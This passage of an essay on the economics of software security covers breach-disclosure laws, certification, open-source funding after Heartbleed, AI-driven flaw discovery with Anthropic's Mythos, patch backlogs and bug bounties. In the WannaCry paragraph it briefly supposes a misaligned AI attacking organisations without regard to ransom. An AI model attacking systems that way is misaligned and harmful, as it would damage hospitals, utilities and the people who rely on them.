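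Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, tracked how promptly 213,810 US companies updated their web server software, using the version numbers that many servers report. Companies with older server software suffered more breaches. After California's disclosure law, companies based there ran server software 1.8–2.8% newer than they otherwise would have. One of his estimates puts the gain at a third of a month, or 1.7%, which implies that the typical software was about 19 months old. Making such software ten days newer does little to hinder an attacker who can exploit a flaw soon after it becomes public.

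The response may have been small because companies had little to fear from their customers. In 2014 hackers stole 56 million card numbers from the US retailer Home Depot. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared debit-card sales over the 20 weeks around the announcement at 188 Home Depot stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles and 114 that did not. Angry customers could easily switch only at the first group of stores, yet sales at the two groups did not diverge.

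That finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The sales estimate has a standard error of about 9%, so the study could have missed a 10% fall. It measured store visits more precisely, and those results make a large loss of customers unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss that was equally large at both groups of stores. Hydari and colleagues mention another retailer whose customers did spend less through the breached sales channel. They moved to an unbreached one, and the effect faded with time.

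Other research casts doubt on whether the laws reduced breaches at all. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, draws on research that found no fall in the number or size of reported breaches after states adopted the laws. But reported breaches are an awkward measure, because a law that requires companies to disclose breaches will raise the count even if the true number falls. Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft instead for this reason.

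*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) compared these laws by what they require. Requiring companies to notify consumers had only a small effect on reports of identity theft. Requiring them to notify state regulators as well reduced reports by about 10%. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased reports by 4%, perhaps because people stopped reading the letters or because the letters prompted more victims to complain. Notifying regulators may help more because they see every company's notices and can follow them up, while a customer gets one letter after the harm is done and has nothing to compare it with. If so, disclosure does more when it reaches someone with the time and power to act on it.

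### Labels, certificates and ingredient lists

Labels are meant to solve the lemons problem more directly, by informing buyers before they pay. Evidence from outside software is encouraging. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that publishing restaurant hygiene grades raised inspection scores and reduced food-borne illness, and that the fattiest salad dressings lost the most market share once they had to carry nutrition labels. In both cases, buyers could compare products when choosing, and the quality being measured was fairly stable, whereas a software product's security can change when someone invents a new attack.

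Anderson was scathing about security certification. Under the Orange Book, an older US scheme, the government evaluated products for its own use. Under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that followed, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, so vendors have reason to look for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory. Disputed cases are bound to look worse than average, but the incentive he describes would apply to any label that vendors pay for.

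Sistany raises a newer problem with Common Criteria certificates. A product can earn one while containing known, unfixed flaws if the evaluator judges that exploiting them would take more effort than the certificate covers. That judgement depends partly on how much time and expertise an attack needs, and AI is reducing both. The scheme reviews a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier.

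Healey and colleagues list consumer labels in the UK, Singapore and the United States among the possible remedies, along with the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a product. Herz argues in *Crumbling bridges* that when buyers cannot see how well a vendor maintains its software, both buyers and vendors do best financially by skimping on maintenance. The paper argues that SBOMs and automatic checking would make it easy to choose the better-maintained product. Herz works for Exiger, a company that sells SBOM analysis.

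SBOMs can speed up the response to an emergency. When CISA asked organisations to look for copies of Java hidden inside other companies' products, a hospital with complete SBOMs could have searched them in minutes. But an SBOM does not reveal flaws in the vendor's own code, or whether the vendor knows about them. Although both works give reasons to expect labels and SBOMs to help, neither measures whether buyers who have them choose safer software.

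### From unknown flaws to known and unfixed ones

In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers know which cars are lemons. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that security is different because sellers are as ignorant as buyers, and calls the result a "Market for Silver Bullets". This objection had some merit while expert searches for flaws were scarce, because a vendor that had never examined its own code closely could not know how many flaws it contained.

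Sistany's argument, published in September 2026, implies that AI is removing vendors' excuse that they don't know about the flaws in their products. Before a vendor scans its product, nobody may know about a given flaw. Afterwards the vendor has a record of it, with a severity rating, and may ship the product anyway. The code is no more dangerous than before, but the vendor now knows about the flaw and the buyer does not, and the price does not reflect it. Cheap discovery of flaws would thus make software more like the used-car market.

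To measure the problem, Sistany proposes a figure called release coverage:

release coverage = flaws fixed before shipping / flaws identified

A flaw counts as identified once someone has confirmed it, removed duplicate reports of it and tied it to the release in question. It counts as fixed only if it is gone from the shipped product, so a workaround that makes it harder to exploit does not count.

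A hypothetical product with 200 discoverable flaws illustrates the ratio's weakness. In the table's first column, the vendor scans all the code, and in the second, it scans only part of the code and finds half the flaws.

| | Full scan | Narrow scan |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws identified | 200 | 100 |
| Fixed before shipping | 120 | 90 |
| Release coverage | 60% | 90% |
| Known flaws shipped | 80 | 10 |
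| Total flaws shipped | 80 | 110 |

The narrow scan leaves the product worse but gives it a much better score. Sistany wants vendors to publish what they scanned and how alongside the ratio, so that buyers can see when a score improved because the vendor searched less thoroughly.

Coverage also counts all flaws equally, though the unfixed ones may be worse than average. Vendors tend to fix the cheapest flaws first, which leaves those in a product's basic design, such as two services that trust each other when they should not. These design flaws are often valuable to attackers. Sistany admits exceptions, since some flaws in code that reads files from strangers are both cheap to fix and very dangerous. The list of unfixed flaws is also valuable, because an attacker who stole it, human or AI, would not have to search for them. Companies often keep this list in the same tracking system as their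 routine work.

All this is inferred, because no figures exist for vendors' release coverage. The nearest figures, which Sistany takes from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, are for operators. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. If operators leave so many publicly listed flaws open, vendors plausibly leave many private ones open too. But installing a patch is different from writing one, so the percentages themselves do not apply to vendors.

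### A tax on looking

A legal duty to fix, or at least disclose, security flaws discourages vendors from looking for them if the duty begins when a vendor learns of a flaw. Sistany therefore warns against imposing this natural remedy carelessly, drawing on Eric Rescorla, who asked in 2004 whether finding security holes was a good idea at all.

Suppose a scan costs $10,000 and finds 200 flaws that cost an average of $5,000 each to fix. With no duty to fix them, the vendor can run the scan and repair whichever flaws it thinks worthwhile. If the law requires it to fix them all, the scan leads to a $1 million repair bill. The vendor can halve that bill by scanning half the code, or avoid it by not scanning, and an outsider who sees only a short list of flaws cannot tell whether the product has few flaws or the vendor stopped searching. Existing duties to report flaws largely avoid this problem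 by applying only after someone exploits a flaw, but until then the vendor can keep the flaw secret.

Sistany argues that a duty is workable only with an independent record, meaning that the findings reach a third party before the vendor can edit them. An auditor with access to the scanner's results, a certification body or a term in a purchase contract could provide this. The closest precedent is CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which covers US federal agencies that already report their vulnerabilities to CISA automatically, but vendors have no such channel to any authority. Sistany accepts that the predicted mechanism would be wrong if a government imposed a duty without an independent record and vendors went on finding as many flaws as before.

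It might be wrong, partly because outsiders now have the tools too. The researchers who found Java4Shell did not work for Oracle, and anyone can read OpenJDK's code. A vendor of open-source software gains little by refusing to scan a product that its customers, rivals and attackers can scan. Closed software is harder to examine from outside, so its vendors can more easily stay ignorant of its flaws, and their customers have more need of an independent record.

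## Shared software and under-resourced operators: public goods and inability to pay

Hospitals, banks and water utilities run much of the same software, and a lot of it is open source and free to use. Some of this software stays weak because no single user has enough reason to pay for its upkeep. Some hospitals and utilities stay weak because they lack the money or staff to improve their security, even though they would benefit from doing so. Funding affects these two problems differently, though people often describe both as underfunding. A patch for a shared component costs about the same to write whether ten organisations use it or ten million, so a modest sum can protect all of them, but installing the patch costs something at every site.

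### Why nobody pays for code that everybody uses

Economists would class open-source code as a public good, because its makers cannot stop anyone from using it and one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. This is good for users, but it leaves few people with a reason to pay.

Suppose an audit of a popular component would cost $200,000 and save each of 10,000 companies $100 in expected losses. Together they would save $1 million. But no company will spend $200,000 to save itself $100, and each would rather wait for the others to pay, which economists call free riding. They might not buy the audit even if none of the harm fell on customers or bystanders, because each company's own share of the harm (*s*) would still be only one ten-thousandth.

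One large user can change the result. If a single company expects to save $300,000, it will pay for the audit by itself and the other 9,999 will benefit. This is Varian's total-effort case, in which the member with the most to gain does all the work. The theory therefore predicts that open-source projects will get about as much money as their largest users find worthwhile for themselves.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

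OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. A flaw in it called Heartbleed, disclosed on 7 April 2014, let attackers steal passwords and private encryption keys from servers. An estimated 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable.

*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) describes the project behind this code as barely functioning. It had no full-time developers, no policy for handling vulnerabilities and almost 1,500 unanswered bug reports and other requests. Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, which ACM Queue estimated would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. The foundation also earned money from consulting, but its customers mostly paid for features and certifications they wanted, so little of that money went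 to general upkeep.

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, set up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit. Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. Walden found that the number of code changes per month roughly tripled. Between 2014 and 2016 the project found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed. The developers also deleted old code, which shrank the program by about a tenth. From 2017 to 2019 people reported about seven flaws a year, and these were less severe on average than earlier ones.

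Many of the companies that relied on OpenSSL could easily have paid four salaries before 2014, and free riding is the natural explanation for why none did. But the salaries may not fully explain the project's recovery, because Heartbleed also brought it publicity. Only 51 people had contributed code before Heartbleed and 554 did afterwards, although most of the newcomers made a single change. Walden's before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the salaries from that of the publicity.

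Large users can also make their own version of shared software instead of paying for the common one. Google made BoringSSL, its own version of OpenSSL, to suit Android and Chrome. This was a sensible way to protect Google's products, but it did less for a hospital running OpenSSL.

The rescue came only after a disaster, and ACM Queue commented that security is "a game you can win only by losing first". The rescue also did not remove every flaw. Two professional audits examined earlier versions of the code, but *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), by the security firm AISLE, reports that OpenSSL announced 12 more vulnerabilities on 27 January 2026, one of high severity, and credits AI with finding all 12.

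### Who pays maintainers now

Technology companies now fund open-source security more regularly, and much of their money passes through two bodies within the Linux Foundation, a grant programme called Alpha-Omega and an industry association called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the two would manage $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also reports that Alpha-Omega has made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million. According to AWS, one of the funders, these grants have paid for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools.

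This money is concentrated on a few projects. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists $5.8 million invested in 14 critical open-source projects and more than 60 audits and other engagements. That is an average of over $400,000 per project, enough to employ people, as the Core Infrastructure Initiative did at OpenSSL. OpenSSF also scores the criticality of 500,000 projects each month. Most of them surely do not need a paid security engineer, but someone has to guess which ones do before another vulnerability like Heartbleed is found.

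GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many developers store their code, gives smaller sums to more projects. Its Secure Open Source Fund gives each project $10,000 and three weeks of security training, followed by check-ins over a year. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* reports that the first 71 projects fixed more than 1,100 flaws detected by CodeQL, its automatic scanner. At $10,000 per project, that comes to about $650 per flaw.

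The figure leaves out what GitHub's own experts cost, and some of the flaws may have been harmless, so this may be less of a bargain than it looks. GitHub also has no comparison group to show what the maintainers would have fixed anyway. It values the $10,000 at about $500 an hour, which implies about 20 hours of paid work per project, the same amount that ACM Queue thought a year of donations to OpenSSL would buy. That may be enough time for a short course that teaches a maintainer to run a scanner and write an emergency plan, but the money is not enough to serve as a salary.

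By February 2026 the fund had paid $1.38 million to 138 projects, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*. A fourth round added more than $500,000 for another 50, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which supports open-source software with public money, is a partner in the programme.

This fits Varian's model fairly well, since the companies paying for shared code are among its heaviest users. Several of them also sell the AI tools that are now finding its flaws. Some companies therefore have reason to fund open source, but they may look after only the components they depend on. An obscure library used mainly in hospital equipment or water pumps may have no wealthy user to fund it.

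### Whether credits for finding flaws pay for fixing them

The largest recent commitment consists mostly of credits for using AI models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive work. According to *Introducing Project Glasswing*, by Linux Foundation head Jim Zemlin (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits across the whole effort, which includes large companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase as well as open-source maintainers. It also donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, so the credits are worth up to 25 times the cash. GitHub also offered more credits than cash in its fourth round. Its *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* lists $100,000 of credits for Microsoft's cloud service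 alongside each project's $10,000 in cash.

Credits help maintainers only if the cost of running a model is what limits their work. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer and open-source maintainer, doubts that it is. He argues that the bottleneck is now working out which possible flaws are real, rather than finding them, and that outsiders can do little to help unless the maintainer already trusts them. If he is right, giving outsiders credits to search a project mostly gives its maintainer more reports to read.

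But AI can also do some of the sorting. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, has Claude search a project for exploitable flaws, starting from each file in turn, and then check each report in a separate run. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100%. AISLE says its system also writes and tests the patches, and that its staff rarely need to change the fixes they review for important projects. Zemlin reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer who had been sceptical, called some AI-written patches "pretty good".

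So credits can buy a good deal of the repair work, including confirming a flaw and writing a first draft of the patch. They probably buy more when the maintainer controls the tool, because maintainers can see how their own AI was set up and what it did, but cannot easily tell whether a stranger's AI has checked a report properly.

Someone still has to take responsibility for the change. GitHub found that even with AI tools, maintainers had to judge what to release. Suppose a maintainer has ten spare hours a week and each flaw takes five hours to confirm and fix. The maintainer can deal with two flaws a week, or ten if AI does everything except an hour of review per flaw. But if AI searches also raise the number of genuine reports from two a week to thirty, twenty will go unanswered each week. More credits for searching would make the queue longer. Cash could pay for another twenty hours of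 review, provided the maintainer, or someone they trust, has the time.

Some of the donors seem to recognise this. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* says that the $12.5 million from March should help maintainers move beyond discovery to "actually deploying fixes". ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* quotes a blunter comment on the same grants: "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". Zemlin is more hopeful, and expects tools that both find and repair flaws to leave maintainers with less security work. That could happen once the backlog of old flaws is gone. Until then, it depends on whether AI reduces the time each flaw takes faster than it increases the number of flaws that need attention.

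### Operators that were not worth attacking

Funding for OpenSSL could pay for a Heartbleed patch, but operators still had to install it. Walden cites research showing that the 100 most popular websites patched within 48 hours, while less popular ones took longer. Equipment that contained a copy of OpenSSL, such as industrial control systems, took weeks to patch because operators had to wait for the manufacturer's update. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, operators never received one.

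*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) is about the slow end of this range. It distinguishes "leading-edge organizations" such as Google, which take cyber risk seriously and can quickly change their defences, from "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone think most companies are closer to the trailing edge. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

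The survey covers businesses in general, so it provides little information about public hospitals, water utilities or local councils. But Murphy and Stone quote the researcher Andrew Lohn, who says that small organisations with too little money for cyber defence often include providers of critical infrastructure.

In their account, these organisations had some reason to spend so little. An attack needed skilled people at most stages, from choosing the target to finding a way through its network. Such people were far scarcer than vulnerable companies, partly because the same skills could earn a good legal salary. The police sometimes caught attackers. Criminals with limited time would therefore go where they expected the highest reward, so a small firm with poor security could reasonably hope to be left alone.

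The Gordon–Loeb model shows how large this effect can be. The table uses the earlier example (*v* = 0.5, with a loss of $5 million to the firm and $20 million in total) and varies only the chance of an attack.

| Chance that anyone attacks | Firm spends | Best for society | Cost to society of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 | $41,000 | $17,000 |
| 100% | $400,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 |

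With these numbers, the firm spends nothing on security if it estimates the chance of an attack at 4% or less. It ignores three-quarters of the harm in both rows, but this costs society little while attacks are rare. If attacks become certain, ignoring the same share costs society about thirty times as much. If the firm doesn't notice the change and still spends nothing, its chance of a breach rises from 1% to 50%.

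Murphy and Stone expect AI to produce a change of this kind. AI can carry out steps that used to need an expert, help non-experts, and leave fewer of the clues that investigators use to identify attackers. It also shortens the time operators have to install a patch. In 2025 one of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and public information about the code to exploit several serious published flaws within hours, and today's models are far more capable.

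Operators also benefited from a shortage of people who could find new flaws. Ptacek writes that "a scarcity of elite attention" protected unglamorous products such as the routers and printers in regional banks and hospitals. The best researchers preferred to study browsers, where a reliable attack was worth much more. According to Sistany's summary, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala similarly thinks that most software was safe only because attacking it was not worth an expert's time. Cheap AI searches for flaws remove that protection, even for operators who were never careless.

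Like Buterin, Chlipala expects defenders to search their own code for flaws before they release it, and treats old systems and untrained teams as a problem for later work. Sistany thinks these systems and teams are most of the problem. Attackers can target old software as soon as the tools exist, while replacing it may take a decade. Ptacek is not very worried about Chrome or iPhones, which experts maintain and which update automatically, but some hospital equipment can't be patched unless someone drives to it and presses a button.

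Being unimportant has never fully protected an organisation from attack. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers and badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service, without anyone having to decide that a particular hospital was worth attacking. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Murphy and Stone put the economic damage at more than $4 billion, though the attackers collected only about $250,000. An attacker that wants something other than money, as a misaligned AI might, would have even less reason to spare organisations that cannot pay a ransom.

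Their other main example, Equifax, suggests that the trailing edge includes wealthy organisations as well as poor ones. In 2017 attackers stole the credit agency's records on about 148 million Americans through a flaw for which a patch was available. Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of its systems, but managers had not acted on these recommendations, and staff missed one old application when they patched the rest. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation. It could have afforded to fix the problem, so stronger incentives or better management might have been enough.

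Some evidence also suggests that the line between good and bad operators is not sharp. Sistany reports that 60–70% of the flaws in CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities are still open after a week, however mature the organisation's security programme. A week gives a large company little time to test a patch, but that may be too long to leave a flaw open if an AI can exploit it within hours.

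### A utility with full information, full liability and no money

Equifax could afford better security but lacked the will to pay for it. A small utility can have the opposite problem: it knows exactly what is wrong and is legally responsible for all the harm an attack would do, but it cannot pay for the repair.

A hypothetical water utility serves 3,000 households and has $100,000 in reserve. Its old control system lets outsiders reach its pumps, and replacing it would cost $250,000. Without the replacement, there is a 5% chance of an attack that does $20 million of harm, so the work would prevent $1 million of expected harm. The utility knows all this and is legally liable for the full $20 million, so there is, at least on paper, no information asymmetry or externality. But with only $100,000, it still can't pay for the replacement.

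The threat of liability is also weaker when the utility has few assets. If everything it owns is worth $2 million, it can lose no more than that, however much harm an attack causes. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. A 5% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $100,000, which is less than the repair costs. A fine would take money that the utility could have spent on the repair. In a market, a business that cannot afford to be safe usually closes, but closing the utility would leave the town without water.

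The utility could borrow, since the repair is worth four times its cost, or it could raise its prices. The whole job comes to $83 per household, or about $8 a year over ten years before interest. Many real utilities that say they have no money could probably do the same, though some would need regulators or local politicians to allow higher bills. These options are less help to a hospital whose income depends on fees set by insurers or the government, or to a poor town where many households already struggle to pay for water.

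Small size is a further problem because some costs stay nearly the same however few customers a utility has. A security engineer paid $150,000 a year would cost this utility's customers $50 per household annually, compared with 15 cents in a city with a million households. Several small utilities could share an engineer or buy a service from a company that looks after many of them, which would often make more sense than giving each its own budget.

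Cheaper AI tools reduce only part of the cost. Suppose $150,000 of the $250,000 is for new equipment and visits to pumping stations, and the rest is for finding flaws, planning and writing software. Even if AI did all of that second group of tasks for free, the utility would still be $50,000 short. If the repair needed only a software update, the same fall in price might eliminate the shortfall.

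This case shows that important systems could stay weak even if the second premise of the underinvestment argument were false. The utility is legally responsible for all the harm and wants to do the work. Murphy and Stone accept that lawsuits may not get small organisations to act, and recommend that governments provide or subsidise security services for them, beginning with audits. An audit would help an operator that does not know its weaknesses, but this utility already has a list of them and needs someone to pay for the new control system and install it.

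Murphy and Stone expect many organisations to increase their spending only after a wave of attacks, when there will be too few security workers to meet demand. A small utility that starts looking for help then will be bidding against companies like Bank of America and may not find anyone.

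## What cheap AI discovery and repair change, and what they leave unpaid

AI has made finding a flaw much cheaper and writing a patch somewhat cheaper. The third premise of the underinvestment argument is that important systems will remain easy to attack anyway. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to test that premise. Anthropic and others had used AI to report thousands of flaws within a few months, and some of the people responsible for fixing them worked far faster than others.

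### The five costs of a fix

A fix consists of several jobs, and different people often pay for them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of finding and fixing flaws into five terms:

total cost = *G* + *V* + *I* + *R* + *T*

| Term | The work it pays for | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| *G*, generating | Searching code and writing up suspected flaws | Much cheaper |
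| *V*, validating | Reproducing each suspected flaw, discarding false alarms and duplicates | Cheaper per report, but many more reports |
| *I*, proving impact | Showing that an attacker could use the flaw | Cheaper, at least for crude demonstrations |
| *R*, packaging | Preparing a patch, tests and an explanation | First drafts are cheaper |
| *T*, triage | Ranking the flaw, reviewing the patch and releasing it | Little change |

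The saving is clearest in *G*. In one campaign, a thousand runs of Mythos cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, so each flaw cost at most $417 to $833 in computing. For *I*, several hundred attempts to write working attacks on the Firefox browser cost about $4,000. Two succeeded, but both were crude and ran in a test version with security features removed.

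Checking AI-generated vulnerability reports can cost more than the search that produced them. An earlier Claude model produced 112 reports for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, so somebody had to read about five reports for each one accepted. If a report takes an expert between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. Pesoli and colleagues assume that the search cost $5,000 to $20,000. Both cost ranges are illustrative, since nobody published the actual costs or hours.

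Suppose a security company spends $7,000 to find, validate, demonstrate and package a flaw in an open-source library, and the maintainer then spends $1,000 worth of time on review and release. If AI cuts the company's cost to $1,000 and the maintainer's stays the same, the total cost per flaw falls from $8,000 to $2,000. But if the company now reports ten flaws where it used to report one, the maintainer, who has to approve every fix, spends $10,000 worth of time instead of $1,000.

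Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source code to pay for validation and packaging as well as the search for vulnerabilities, and to give maintainers tested patches. They would judge this work by accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time. Their model ends when the fix is released, so it leaves out what operators spend installing it.

### What became of 5,087 reports

The best data on the later costs comes from Anthropic (2026), which publishes a dashboard of the flaws that Mythos and its other models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it showed:

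| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Much of the narrowing happens before maintainers hear anything. The firms had reviewed only a sixth of the suspected flaws, and only 1,862 of the flaws they confirmed had reached maintainers. The other 3,225 reports that maintainers received came directly from Anthropic, without outside review. Anthropic can afford to hire experts and has engaged six firms, yet it describes human review as the "rate limiting step". Some of the delay therefore comes from a shortage of people who can check the flaws, which would exist even if every maintainer were paid a salary.

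The second bottleneck is the maintainers, who had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 more reports a day and maintainers released about 3 patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

In May, Anthropic expected many more patches to land soon because most of its reports were recent, but the pace has not picked up. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's late-August total as 421 patches, which works out to about 3.4 a day before the May forecast and 3.1 a day after it.

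The backlog of 4,458 exaggerates the danger, however. Some of the unreviewed reports will be false alarms. Others describe real mistakes that a maintainer may reasonably leave alone, for example because an attacker can't reach the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that the firms count these as real. Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also found that Claude overstates severity. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one turned out to be a vulnerability.

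The counts are rough. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and Garrity could trace only 202 of the 421 patches in Anthropic's public list. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its report total in November, so the true number of new reports per day may be higher than 21.

Maintainers seem to fix the serious flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 flaws rated high or critical, or 14%. Combined with the dashboard's totals for that date, this implies that they had patched about 2% of the rest. That order makes sense when time is short, and it makes the low overall rate less alarming. But 455 of the 530 were still open, although many had been reported only weeks earlier.

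### Companies that repaired their own code

Companies have moved much faster on their own software. Claude Security is an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In the three weeks after its release, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single version of its browser, Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity. Microsoft averaged about 100 security fixes a month before June. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

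Anthropic says its customers were fast because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. This explanation combines two causes. First, a company has a motive to fix its own systems, because it would suffer from an attack on them, and it has paid staff. Second, its procedure is easier, because its engineers already know the code, can run the full set of tests and have permission to release the result. An outsider has to convince a stranger that the flaw is real, keep it secret in the meantime and wait for a release.

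Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. If 21 reports arrive each day and each takes two weeks, about 300 will be open at any time. If each takes the full 90 days that the industry customarily allows before publishing a flaw, about 1,900 will be open. The actual number is 4,458. Normal disclosure procedure can therefore explain some of the backlog, but more than half of the open reports have probably waited longer than it requires.

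The remaining flaws may be unpatched because maintainers lack time or consider them harmless, or because nobody maintains the project any more. No published figures show how common each reason is. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down so that they can design patches, which suggests that lack of time is a major reason.

Mozilla falls between volunteer open-source projects and companies that sell closed software, because Firefox is open source but Mozilla employs engineers to maintain it. Those engineers ran Mythos inside a testing system they had already built, which tried many inputs in parallel, removed duplicates, tracked each bug, checked the patches and fed them into the next release. Mozilla had paid for much of this apparently better procedure over many years because Firefox is its own product. Volunteer projects have the same technical options but usually lack the funding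 to use them.

Motive and money therefore probably explain more of the difference than disclosure rules do. The comparison favours companies, though. Anthropic does not say how many flaws Claude Security found, so the 2,100 patches could cover most of them or only a few. Its customers also chose to buy a repair tool and may have started with the easiest fixes. Still, the figures show that organisations that want to repair their own code can now do so at a rate that would have been hard to imagine in 2025.

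### Paying for reports that anyone can produce

Vendors also pay outsiders to find flaws, through bug bounties. Google paid more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before. AI should make these programs more productive, but it has filled their queues with worthless reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) notes that Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for many vendors, reported a 334% rise in its queue over three weeks. Some programs now require a working demonstration of each flaw, limit how many reports a newcomer can send, or take a deposit that they keep if the report is junk. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026.

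Oyama and colleagues point out that these rules burden honest researchers but not attackers, who don't file reports. In their model, researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. Stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9, so attackers win more races, but the vendor has fewer reports to read. If reading reports costs nothing, the rules raise the vendor's total cost by 9%. At one of the higher reading costs tested, they lower it by 6%.

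The percentages come from made-up inputs. The model also leaves out junk reports, which are the reason for the rules. At its main settings, a vendor that freely adjusts its payments gains nothing from stricter rules. Still, it is clear enough that a vendor that closes its bounty saves staff time while its customers bear part of the added risk.

Pesoli and colleagues expect bounty programs to start paying less for a bare report and more for one that comes with a reproduction, tests and a proposed patch. This would give finders a reason to validate and package their reports themselves. Vendors that can afford bounties would benefit more than volunteer projects.

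### Patches that operators do not install

A patch that exists and costs nothing to download seems to make fixing cheap. The best evidence on whether operators then install it is the record for CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), since nobody can reasonably dismiss these flaws as theoretical. Besides the fall in the share that operators fully fixed, the Verizon figures that Sistany reports show them getting slower and leaving more flaws untouched:

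| KEV flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Not touched at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

Operators seem to have worked at least as hard as before and still fallen further behind. The security company Qualys, which contributed data to the report, found that the number of cases to deal with (each case is one such flaw on one system) rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. If the percentages applied directly to those cases, operators would have fixed about 112 million in the first year and 137 million in the second, a rise of more than a fifth. This estimate is rough because the percentages may be based on a different way of counting flaws, but it is consistent with Qualys's finding that the typical time to close a case, among those that operators did close, stayed at nine days.

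These figures support the premise that systems stay vulnerable after a patch is available. They are weaker evidence that operators refuse cheap repairs, because installing a patch still takes staff time and can interrupt a service. The data also ends before Mythos appeared in April 2026, so it covers a period when operators had far fewer patches to handle than they do now.

Delaying some patches can be reasonable. CISA's June 2026 directive gives US federal agencies three days to fix a flaw that meets all of its danger criteria. It lets them leave the least urgent flaws until the system's next major upgrade, with no fixed date. Sistany thinks CISA is right to set priorities, but notes that the criteria partly reflect how likely an outsider is to find a flaw. Cheap AI searches make that likelihood harder to judge, especially for deep design flaws in systems that are not directly exposed to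 the internet.

### The flood of autumn 2026

VulnCheck's count of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives a count of 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI searches. Anthropic's programme accounts for only about 0.5% of the total, so the increase does not depend on one company. Part of the growth is an artefact of more organisations being able to register flaws, according to the public tracker Zero Day Clock.

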